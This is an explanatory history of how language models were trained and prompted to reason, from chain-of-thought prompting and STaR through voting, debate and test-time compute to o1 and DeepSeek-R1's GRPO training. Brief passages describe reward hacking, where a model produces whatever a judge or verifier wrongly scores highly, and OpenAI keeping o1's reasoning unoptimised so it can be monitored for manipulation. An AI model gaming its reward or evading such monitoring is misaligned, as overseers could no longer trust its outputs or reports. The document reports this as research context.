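# Self-improving reasoning and collaboration in the language models of late 2024

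## Reasoning step by step and pooling answers before September 2024

Large language models are programs that continue text, and many people have used them as chatbots since the end of 2022. In the last months of 2024, new models began to solve mathematics, science, coding and puzzle problems that earlier ones had failed. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, released o1 in September and announced o3 in December, and other developers followed with open models, which anyone can download and run. The developers had trained these systems on worked solutions that the models themselves had generated. Part of the gain came from the cruder method of running many copies of a model on one problem and then voting on the answers, selecting the best attempt or dividing up the work.

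Neither self-improving reasoning nor collaboration was new in late 2024. Between January 2022 and August 2024, researchers published the training loop, the voting, the exchange of answers between copies of a model, and many of the objections. Readers need this history to judge what the late-2024 systems could do that earlier ones could not, and whether that ability carries over to new problems.

### Tokens, chains of thought and benchmark scores

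A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens so far. A program then picks one and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding. Drawing a token at random in proportion to the probabilities is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If token *i* has the score z_i, the chance of drawing it at temperature T is proportional to exp(z_i/T). For example, if two tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at T = 1, they have probabilities of roughly 94% and 6% at T = 0.5. Because sampling is random, two runs on the same question can differ at an early token and finish with different answers. Each run is called a sample, and each running copy of the model, with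 its own text, is called an instance.

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they adjust its parameters (the billions of numbers inside it) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, they adjust the parameters further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead of examples. The model generates an output, a rule or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more probable and low-scoring ones less so. For a mathematics problem, the reward can simply be 1 if the final answer matches the key and 0 if it does not.

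The method that opened this period required no further training. Researchers usually put a few solved questions into the prompt, each with only its final answer, and let the model continue the pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) also wrote out the intermediate steps, which they called a chain of thought. In their illustration, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the solved example explains that the cans hold 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model is then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 and bought 6 more. It answered 27 when the example gave only the final answer, but correctly wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, when the example included the steps.

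With eight such examples in the prompt, the largest GPT and PaLM models (from OpenAI and Google) more than doubled their scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that take two to eight calculation steps. The improvement appeared only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored lower than when the examples gave only answers. Within a year or so, researchers also found that the examples were unnecessary. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a plain instruction such as "Let's think step by step" is enough to bring out the steps.

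Wei and colleagues tested why writing out the steps helps by trying three substitutes on GSM8K. Having the model generate only an equation before its answer helped little. Having it print a row of dots as long as the equation, to see whether extra computation alone explained the gain, left the score at about the baseline, as did putting the reasoning after the answer. So the gain depended on both the content of the steps and their position before the answer. The researchers also checked reasoning chains from LaMDA, another Google model, by hand. Of 50 chains that ended in a right answer, 48 were sound and two had reached the right number by coincidence. Of 50 that ended in a wrong answer, 46% were correct apart from a minor slip such as a calculator error, and the rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

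A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, and the score on a set like GSM8K is the share of final answers that match the key. Several things can change that share without any change in the model's ability to reason. On a multiple-choice test with five options, random guessing earns about 20%. The training text may contain the test problems or close copies of them, which researchers call contamination. The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed, since pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is correct and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is. Scores on small tests are also noisy. A model with a true success rate of 80% will usually score between about 72% and 88% on a test of 100 problems, depending on which problems are included. Some noise remains even with greedy decoding. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran one unchanged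 model twice over the same 200 mathematics problems, and 16 of the verdicts flipped between right and wrong.

### Three meanings of "self-improving"

Writers use "self-improving" for largely unrelated things. In self-correction, the model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it within a single response. Its parameters don't change, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the next question. In self-training, developers collect the model's outputs, keep those that pass some test, and train the model on them, which changes its parameters. In the most ambitious sense, engineers use a model to help build its successor by writing code, running experiments and analysing results.

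Evidence that a model can correct its own answers, learn from its own outputs, or design a training run is weak evidence that it can do the other two. A model may be very bad at finding errors in its own drafts and still produce excellent training data, because in self-training its answers can be checked against an answer key. A model that gains ten points from self-training has not shown that it can design a training run. Before late 2024, the serious experiments were on self-correction and self-training.

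### The STaR loop

Chain-of-thought prompting left a practical problem. Models gave better answers after training on worked solutions, but people had to write those solutions, which was expensive. Bare answers were plentiful. *STaR* (the Self-Taught Reasoner), by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), turned a large set of questions with bare answers, plus about ten worked examples, into a large set of worked solutions. It used GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, in a loop that ran as follows.

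1. With the worked examples in the prompt, the model generated a chain of thought and a final answer for every training question.
2. The researchers compared each final answer with the key and kept only the solutions that ended correctly.
3. For each question that the model had failed, they put the correct answer into the prompt as a hint and had it generate a chain leading there. They kept the chains that arrived, and deleted the hint from the training example, as though the model had found the solution unaided. They named this step rationalization.
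4. They fine-tuned the model on everything they had kept, starting each time from the original pretrained parameters to avoid overfitting.
5. They went back to the first step with the newly trained model, and stopped when performance levelled off.

Without rationalization, the training loop stalls. A question that the model never answers correctly contributes no training example, so after some rounds the model keeps solving the same questions and no new ones are added. Rationalization gives the model the correct answer, so it can generate a chain of reasoning backwards from it.

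The loop is close to reinforcement learning that maximizes the expected number of correct answers. The gradient of this objective, the direction in which to move the parameters, is the average of 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(ŷ, r | x), where x is the question, r the chain, ŷ the model's answer and y the true answer. The indicator 1(ŷ = y) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so wrong solutions contribute nothing, just as the filter in the second step removes them. Zelikman and colleagues described STaR as an approximation to this objective. It takes one greedy solution per question, where a full method would average over many, and it trains for several steps on the same batch.

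On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-J scored 36.6% with chain-of-thought prompting and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers alone. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about thirty times larger. These scores are on the development questions, and the researchers reported the best result before performance levelled off, which probably inflates the figure slightly. On addition of two long numbers, STaR reached 89.5% accuracy after 16 rounds, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 examples without steps. After the researchers added longer sums late in training, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit additions, although it had not trained on sums of those lengths.

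Results on GSM8K were weaker. The score more than tripled, from 3.1% with prompting to 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for fine-tuning on answers alone. Rationalization accounted for 0.6 percentage points, or about eight of the 1,319 problems.

Two of the limits that Zelikman and colleagues listed matter for later work. First, a right answer does not guarantee right reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a model can pick the correct option one time in five by luck, and the filter then lets a worthless chain into the training set. Some of these chains just assert that the question implies the answer. Sampling more attempts at a higher temperature made the problem worse because it produced more lucky answers, and in arithmetic the steps eventually became nonsense. Second, the model must already solve some problems for the loop to start. The older, smaller GPT-2 solved too few to provide useful training data,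 even in arithmetic.

These methods all rely on oracle supervision, which means that known true answers determine which of the model's solutions count as correct. Later audits, such as that of Xu and colleagues, have been sceptical that this kind of training teaches a model anything it could not already do sometimes. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that V-STaR, a successor to STaR, used the wrong solutions that STaR had discarded to train a verifier, a second model that judges solutions, and gained 4% to 17% on code and mathematics tests. Another successor, Quiet-STaR, had the model generate short hidden rationales alongside each token of ordinary text, so the method no longer depended on question-and-answer sets.

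Zelikman and colleagues also suggested generating many solutions and treating the most common answer as correct, instead of using an answer key. They took the idea from a paper that had appeared the same month.

### Majority voting

In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) replaced the single greedy chain with 40 chains sampled at a moderate temperature. They still prompted the model with worked examples, but took the most common final answer, regardless of the reasoning that led to it. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, without additional training or a verifier.

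A majority vote over several independent attempts improves accuracy when each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong, and reduces it when each is more likely to be wrong. If five attempts are each correct with probability 0.6, the majority is correct when three, four or five of them are. There are ten ways to choose which three succeed, so the probability of exactly three successes is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 34.6%. The probability of four is 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 25.9%, and of five, 0.6⁵ = 7.8%. The total is 68%, eight points better than a single attempt. With a success rate of 0.4, the same calculation gives 32%, eight points worse than a single attempt.

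| One attempt correct | Majority of 5 correct | Majority of 25 correct | At least one of 5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% | 99% |
| 80% | 94% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The last column is pass@5, which explains much of the later interest in verifiers. At a success rate of 40%, at least one of five attempts is correct 92% of the time, but a vote picks the correct answer only 32% of the time. A person or program that could recognise the correct answer would raise accuracy from 32% to 92%.

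The table assumes that a correct answer needs more than half the votes. That is true when there are two possible answers, but word problems have thousands, so the right answer can win with fewer. If a model gives the right number 30% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong numbers at 10% each, then 40 samples will contain about twelve votes for the right answer and about four for each of the others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same 30% to show that the vote can be right even when the model is usually wrong. This works only if the errors are scattered. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct reasoning tends to agree in its result more than incorrect reasoning does, and *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) now gives this as the standard rationale.

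Majority voting fails when samples share errors. If a misleading question leads 40% of samples to the same wrong number while 30% reach the right one, adding votes only makes the wrong result more certain. In the extreme case, where five attempts always succeed or fail together, a vote among five attempts that are each right 60% of the time is still right only 60% of the time. Samples from one model share its training and therefore many of its mistakes, so in practice they fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

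The effect of voting depends on the model's success rate on each problem, not on its average over the benchmark. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark may have a 90% chance of success on half of the problems and a 30% chance on the other half. If each problem has only two possible answers, a majority vote over five samples is right 99% of the time on the easy half and 16% on the hard half, so the score falls to about 58%.

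The published results fit this. On a task with two possible answers, tracking whether a coin still shows heads after some flips, UL2, an open model of 20 billion parameters, was right 50.4% of the time with a single answer and 50.5% with a vote over 40 samples. On GSM8K, UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, while a version of GPT-3 rose from 60.1% to 78.0%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to that solution, and PaLM scored 74.1%, compared with 74.4% for a plain count. The model's probabilities for right and wrong solutions were nearly the same, so in that form at least they were not useful for deciding which answers to trust.

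Gains from voting flatten after about 40 samples, and a vote needs final answers that a program can compare. Essays and plans don't have such answers, which is one reason researchers looked for ways to have model instances exchange text.

### Debate and mixture-of-agents

*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a procedure in which several instances of one model first answer a question separately. A program then copies the other instances' answers into each instance's prompt, asks for an updated answer, and repeats this for a set number of rounds. The instances do not take sides as people do in a debate. They have the same parameters and usually the same instructions, and they exchange only text.

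In one of their examples, a treasure chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One instance set up a muddled equation and reached 225 gems by trial and error. Another computed 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for the correct total of 595. In the second round, the first instance was given the other's solution in its prompt. It corrected the number of rubies but kept a wrong formula for the emeralds and answered 560. In the third round, both answered 595.

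Debate among three instances of the model behind ChatGPT over two rounds scored 81.8% on short arithmetic expressions, compared with 67.0% for a single instance and 69.0% for a majority vote among three. On GSM8K, debate scored 85.0%, a single instance 77.0% and the vote 81.0%. Each test had 100 problems, and the reported margins on GSM8K were about four points either way, so debate's lead over voting there is no larger than the noise. The arithmetic result is more reliable. Debate also used more computation than voting, with at least six generated answers to three. In a trial of just 20 problems that paired ChatGPT with Google's Bard, ChatGPT solved 14, Bard solved 11 and the pair solved 17.

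Du and colleagues found cases in which every instance began with a wrong answer and the exchange ended in a right one, which a vote can never achieve. But the exchange could also settle on a wrong answer, which the final texts then affirmed with full confidence. The instances readily agreed with one another, and Du and colleagues thought this might come from training on human approval. Prompts that made an instance keep its own solution for longer slowed convergence and improved the final answers. Gains levelled off after four rounds.

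*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) followed in June 2024 with a design that arranges models in layers. Several models, the proposers, each answer the user's request. A program passes all their answers and the original request to every model in the next layer, with an instruction to synthesise them into one better response and a warning that some may be biased or incorrect. After the last layer of proposers, a single model, the aggregator, writes the final text. The standard version used six open models in three layers, counting the aggregator as the third, which makes thirteen model calls for one reply.

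Mixture-of-agents scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model. The benchmark has 805 everyday instructions, and a judge built on GPT-4 compares each reply with one from an earlier GPT-4. The score is the share of comparisons won, corrected for length. Variety among the proposers helped. In a two-layer version, six different models scored 61.3%, six samples from one model scored 56.7%, and a single proposer scored 47.8%. The aggregator also did better when it wrote a new reply than when it chose among the ones it received.

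Unlike GSM8K, this benchmark has no answer key, and its score records which replies a language model prefers. Its designers report that its rankings track human preferences closely, but the score is weak evidence about reasoning. A synthesis of six replies is likely to be fuller than any one of them, and the judge may prefer fuller replies. On FLASK, another of the tests, the weak point of mixture-of-agents was conciseness.

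### Doubts about self-correction

A method that took less compute was to have a single instance of the model review and correct its own answer. Du and colleagues tested this as a baseline. Scores rose from 67.0% to 72.1% on arithmetic, but fell from 77.0% to 75.0% on GSM8K and from 63.9% to 57.7% on MMLU, a broad test of exam knowledge.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answers without outside feedback. On reasoning problems, models of the time mostly failed to improve their answers, and sometimes made them worse. A later summary in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) makes the stronger claim that performance declined on every benchmark Huang and colleagues tried. It also cites separate work in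 which leading models could not reliably locate mistakes, even in simple and unambiguous cases. That work names this inability as a main cause of failed self-correction.

Outside feedback may come from people, from tools such as a program that runs the code, or from other models. It may also come from the answer key, and reported results that rely on the key deserve suspicion. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and a round of revision corrects 10 of its 40 wrong answers but makes 15 of its 60 right answers wrong. If the model is asked to revise every answer, its score falls to 55. If the experimenter uses the key to request revisions only of wrong answers, no right answer can be lost and the score rises to 70, though the model is no better at revising. A user with a new problem has no key, so only the 55 helps predict how the model will do for that user.

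Huang and colleagues raised a similar objection to debate. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang's group repeated the set-up of three instances and two rounds on GSM8K, gave plain voting the same number of generated answers, and found that debate did no better. Together with the margins in the original table, this suggests that on grade-school mathematics most of debate's gain over a single instance came from having more answers. This may not hold for harder tasks, and comparisons at equal computation in 2025 and 2026 gave more mixed results.

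### Snell and colleagues on test-time compute

By the summer of 2024, there were several ways to use more computation on a question after training had ended, known as test-time compute, but evidence on how well they worked conflicted. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the conflict in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*. They proposed that the best way to use a fixed amount of computation depends on how hard the question is for the particular model. They worked with a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 test questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems for secondary-school students. To measure difficulty, they drew 2,048 answers per question and sorted the questions into five equal groups by the share of correct answers.

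They first looked at search with a verifier. The simplest form is best-of-N, in which the model draws N complete solutions and the verifier picks one. Their verifier was a process reward model, which scores every step of a solution as well as its end. They ran the model forward many times from each intermediate step and used the share of runs that ended correctly as that step's score, without human labels. Step scores can guide a beam search, in which the program draws several candidates for the first step, keeps those with the highest scores, draws continuations of each, and repeats until the solutions are complete.

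Beam search beat best-of-N on small budgets but lost the advantage as budgets grew. Sorting the problems into five groups by difficulty showed why. On the two easiest groups, more search made the results worse, because a strong search finds text that the verifier wrongly scores highly, such as solutions that end in repetitive filler or are cut down to a step or two. Beam search was consistently better than best-of-N on the third and fourth groups, and no method made much progress on the hardest.

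Snell and colleagues then turned to revision, and agreed with Huang and colleagues that prompting alone does little. They therefore fine-tuned a model to revise, using sequences of up to four wrong answers followed by a right one. They picked wrong answers that resembled the right one so that the model would learn to edit rather than start afresh. Success rates then rose with each revision, even past the four that the training had covered. But the training sequences had never included a right answer that the model should leave unchanged, and the model turned about 38% of right answers into wrong ones at the next revision. Snell and colleagues therefore kept the whole sequence and chose an answer from it by majority vote or with the verifier.

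With that in place, a chain of successive revisions did slightly better than the same number of independent attempts. Easy questions did best when the whole budget went to revisions. Harder ones needed a mixture of revisions and independent attempts, presumably because revising a first draft helps little when its approach is wrong. Choosing the best method for each difficulty group matched or beat best-of-N with up to four times less computation, for instance 64 samples instead of 256.

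The last experiment tested whether extra computation at test time could replace a bigger model. It compared the small model plus extra computation with a model about 14 times its size that answered once, greedily, with total computation held equal. A larger model needs more computation to train and to generate each answer, but training happens only once, so the small model's allowance per answer shrinks as use grows. If R is the ratio of tokens generated in use to tokens seen in pretraining, and M is the ratio of the models' sizes, the small model can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times its normal computation per answer. For M = 14, that is about 258 times when R is 0.16, 63 times when R is 0.79, and 16 times when R is 22. Extra computation at test time did better on easy and middling questions and under light use, while the larger model did better on the hardest questions and under heavy use.

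Snell and colleagues acknowledge that their fourfold reduction in computation excludes the 2,048 samples per question used to sort the questions. They also had to fine-tune models specially for revising and verifying, and they tested one family of models on one kind of problem. Despite these limits, later work has supported their central claim. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) again found that the best strategy varies with the model, the verifier and the difficulty, and reported that with the right strategy a model of 1 billion parameters could beat one of 405 billion on 500 MATH problems. Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, compared methods across eight open models and found none that was best in every case.

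On the hardest fifth of the questions, voting, search and revision had all added next to nothing, and Snell and colleagues concluded that more pretraining was likely a better use of computation. They also suggested training the model on the better answers it produces with extra computation, then repeating the process with the improved model, as in STaR but with a stronger generator. Their paper came out in August 2024, and OpenAI released o1 the following month.

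## How o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were trained to reason (September 2024 to January 2025)

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released an early version, o1-preview, the same day. The accompanying post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), described the training in a few sentences. OpenAI wrote that a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. According to OpenAI, the model had learned to notice and correct its own mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones, and change its approach when the first one wasn't working. Earlier models had mostly failed to correct their own mistakes when researchers only prompted them to.

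OpenAI also published two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam, with one attempt per problem. One plotted accuracy against the computation used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computation used to answer. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but the compute axes were logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the computation by the same factor. If a tenfold increase added 15 points, for example, a model at 40% would need ten times the computation to reach 55% and a hundred times to reach 70%. Before o1, developers had improved their models mainly by pretraining bigger ones on more text. OpenAI wrote that the limits on scaling its new method differed substantially from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them.

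The post left out most of what another laboratory would need to repeat the work. OpenAI did not disclose the model's size, the problems it was trained on, how the reward was computed, or whether people had written any example solutions. It also hid o1's chains of thought, apart from a few published samples, and showed users only a summary written by a model. OpenAI listed user experience and competitive advantage among its reasons, but the one it explained at length was monitoring. It might one day want to check the chain of thought for signs that the model was manipulating a user. That check would be of little use if training had taught the model to write reasoning that looked acceptable, so OpenAI did not want to train the chain of thought to follow its policies or users' preferences. It also did not want to show users a chain of thought that had not had that training.

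Outsiders had to infer the rest from general principles. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, a journalist's account from the following week, explains why reinforcement learning suits long chains of thought better than imitation does. A model that learns by imitation gets credit for reproducing the next token of an example, so if the example reads "2+2=4", then "two and two make four" is as wrong as "2+2=5". Errors also accumulate. With a 2% chance of error at each step, a model completes 50 steps without a mistake only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

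A learner that copies an expert also rarely sees how to recover from mistakes, because experts make few of them. Stéphane Ross, then a graduate student, ran into this problem in 2009 when he trained a program to play a kart-racing game by copying him. He kept to the middle of the track, so the program had no examples to follow once it drifted off. Reinforcement learning scores the final result, so it reinforces any habit that helps a model recover from a mistake.

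Understanding AI tested GPT-4o and o1 on a puzzle about seating fifteen wedding guests, several of whom refused to sit together, at five tables. GPT-4o filled three tables, leaving only two for three guests who all had to sit apart, and finished the plan anyway. o1 worked for 35 seconds, reconsidered its tables along the way, and produced a valid plan. In the same tests, however, o1-preview suggested illegal chess moves, and the o1 models routed a driver across a closed street.

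### What AIME, GPQA and Codeforces test

OpenAI chose the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) because the leading models already did so well on GSM8K and MATH that those benchmarks no longer separated them. AIME has 15 problems for the strongest high-school students in the United States. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a guess is very unlikely to be right. One problem from 2024 defines a number as "b-eautiful" if it has two digits in base b and those digits add up to its square root. For example, 81 is 13-eautiful, because 81 = 6 × 13 + 3 and 6 + 3 = 9. The task is to find the smallest base with more than ten such numbers.

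GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and Diamond is a particularly difficult subset. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%. A typical question gives two quantum states that last 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds and asks which of four energy differences would let a physicist tell them apart. The solver has to know that a short-lived state has an uncertain energy, calculate an uncertainty of roughly 10⁻⁶ electronvolts, and pick the only option well above it, 10⁻⁴ electronvolts.

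The website Codeforces hosts programming contests. Competitors write programs that must give the right output on hidden test cases within a time limit, and the site rates competitors on a scale like the one used in chess. OpenAI simulated these contests and reported the following scores.

| | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond, one attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
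| Codeforces rating | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| Codeforces percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |

OpenAI reported inconsistent AIME scores for GPT-4o. The main text of its post gives 12%, or 1.8 problems out of 15. The appendix gives 9.3% for a single attempt and 13.4% for a majority vote among 64 attempts, and OpenAI did not explain why the 12% matches neither. The 9.3% is the right score to compare with o1's 74.4%, because both are single-attempt scores from the same table. Whichever GPT-4o score is used, the improvement is far too large to be noise.

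OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for test-time compute unless it stated otherwise, so even a single attempt used a lot of compute. The Codeforces ratings come from simulated contests that allowed ten submissions per problem. On GPQA, most of the improvement over GPT-4o came from physics, where the score rose from 59.5% to 92.8%. Chemistry rose from 40.2% to 64.7%, and biology only from 61.6% to 69.2%. One plausible reason is that physics questions depend more on multi-step calculation and biology questions more on recall.

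OpenAI also had experts with PhDs answer the GPQA questions and found that o1 outscored them. It cautioned that this did not make the model more capable than a PhD in all respects. Human raters who compared replies to open-ended requests preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not in some language tasks.

### The first followers

Other developers had comparable models by the end of November. On 20 November, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2024) released DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and claimed that it performed at the level of o1-preview on AIME and MATH. The company also reported that the model's AIME score rose steadily as it wrote longer chains of thought, which users could read. The newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* gives DeepSeek's figures as 52.5% on AIME, against 44.6% for o1-preview, and 91.6% on MATH, against 85.5%. The new model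 scored highest on three of the six benchmarks that DeepSeek reported.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an open model with 32 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team, appeared the same month. DeepSeek later measured it at 50.0% on AIME and 54.5% on GPQA Diamond, slightly ahead of o1-preview on competition mathematics and far behind on graduate science. These releases showed that OpenAI's lead was short, but DeepSeek's announcement did not describe the training.

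DeepSeek published that account in January 2025, together with the parameters of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The account was the first detailed public explanation of how to train a model of this kind, and *Nature* later published a revised version. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe training DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone and then using it to help produce R1, the version meant for the public.

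### A reward for answers that a program can check

Training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had been pretrained but not fine-tuned. The prompt for each training question instructed the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, and to mark where each began and ended, but gave no advice on how to reason. The model produced 16 responses to each question, and a program scored them.

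In mathematics, the program compared the final answer with the key and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. It ran code against test cases and checked multiple-choice answers by their letter. Guo and colleagues used about 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. They left out mathematical proofs because a program could not easily judge them. A second reward, with equal weight, went to responses that put the reasoning and the answer in the required places.

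DeepSeek did not use a model to judge answers to these questions because it had found that, during long training runs, a model learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not it is correct. Researchers call this reward hacking, and Snell and colleagues had seen a similar effect in search. Checking answers against a key avoids this problem but, as in STaR, also rewards lucky guesses. The science questions had four to eight options, so a random guess earned the full reward between an eighth and a quarter of the time.

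### The GRPO update

A scored set of responses doesn't yet determine how to change the model's parameters. DeepSeek used an algorithm that it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) the previous February, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It judges each response against the other responses to the same question. If response *i* has the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

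Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right response has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right responses more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one response is right, as on a harder question, it has an advantage of +3.87 and each wrong one has −0.26. If 12 are right, as on an easy question, each right response has +0.58 and each wrong one has −1.73. Training therefore adjusts most strongly for rare successes on hard questions and rare failures on easy ones.

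If all 16 responses are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the question. The reward for the correct layout likewise has no effect once every response earns it. Some later versions of the algorithm, including the one in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), discard any group whose responses are all right or all wrong.

The update itself adjusts the parameters to maximize the following quantity, averaged over the questions, where G is the number of responses in a group:

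J = (1/G) × Σ_i [ min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i) A_i) − β D_i ]

ρ_i is the probability that the model now assigns to response *i*, divided by the probability it assigned when it generated the response. At the start of an update, ρ_i is 1. J increases when ρ_i rises for a response with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. The clip function keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far the model can move from one batch. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of 1.73, raising the ratio from 1 to 1.2 increases the first term from 1.73 to 2.08. Raising it to 1.3 adds nothing more, because the formula takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped values.

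The last term, D_i, is a penalty that grows as the model drifts from a reference copy of itself, and β sets its weight. For R1-Zero, Guo and colleagues set β to 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the penalty restrained the model only lightly. Researchers have since often dropped the penalty, as in *Reasoning Curriculum* and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026). The clipping was also loose in R1's later training. Guo and colleagues set ε to 10, which lets a token's probability rise elevenfold before the limit applies, because lower values cut off the learning signal for many tokens.

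Unlike STaR, GRPO also trains on wrong solutions, making them less likely. It draws 16 random samples per question, while STaR took a single greedy solution. A model that solves a question only 5% of the time therefore has a 56% chance of producing at least one correct response among the 16, and GRPO gives that response a large weight.

The usual algorithm at the time, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), judges responses with the help of a second model, called a value model, which is about as large as the first and predicts the eventual reward from a partly written response. This takes a lot of computation, and the prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, in which the model being trained may later abandon what it wrote at the start. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on MATH with a smaller model and found that PPO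 did much worse than GRPO with PPO's usual settings, but nearly as well after careful tuning. GRPO's practical advantage is therefore that it needs less computation and is easier to use.

GRPO alone cannot explain R1-Zero's results. In *DeepSeekMath*, the algorithm raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. That model had already been trained on worked solutions, got its rewards from a second model, and could write at most 1,024 tokens per response. R1-Zero started from a far larger model, got its rewards from fixed rules, and could write up to 32,768 tokens per response, later 65,536.

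### R1-Zero

DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. The reinforcement learning ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 scored responses per question, for a total of about 5.3 million responses. This took 512 graphics processors roughly 198 hours. At a rental price of $2 per processor-hour, Guo and colleagues estimated the cost at $202,000, or $294,000 including the later work on R1. Neither figure includes pretraining the base model.

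Over the training run, the share of AIME 2024 problems that R1-Zero solved in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek-V3, built from the same base model with conventional fine-tuning, scored 39.2%. R1-Zero's accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while its accuracy on the easier levels reached 90% or more early and stayed there. It scored 75.8% on GPQA Diamond, close to o1's 77.3%.

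During training, the model gave steadily longer answers on average and increasingly reviewed its steps and tried alternatives, although nobody had shown it how to check its work and the reward did not favour long answers. Guo and colleagues asked three people to list words that signal reflection, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "retry", and counted them throughout training. The total rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000. Part of the increase may come from longer responses, since the researchers doubled the length limit at step 8,200.

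Guo and colleagues' best-known example is an equation with nested square roots, √(a − √(a + x)) = x. Partway through the algebra, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and began again. They present this as the moment when the model learned to rethink. However, the steps printed after the exclamation start by squaring both sides, as before, so the example shows a restart more clearly than an insight. The counts of reflective words and the rising scores are better evidence that the model had a habit of rethinking and benefited from it.

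To reduce the chance that R1-Zero had memorized test problems, DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a run of ten consecutive words or symbols with a test question or its solution, and took its mathematics training questions from competitions held before 2023. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. They had also used AIME as their main guide during development, which tends to inflate the final score a little. The finished R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which appeared after its release, compared with 79.8% for 2024. The small drop suggests that R1 did not rely much on memory of the 2024 problems.

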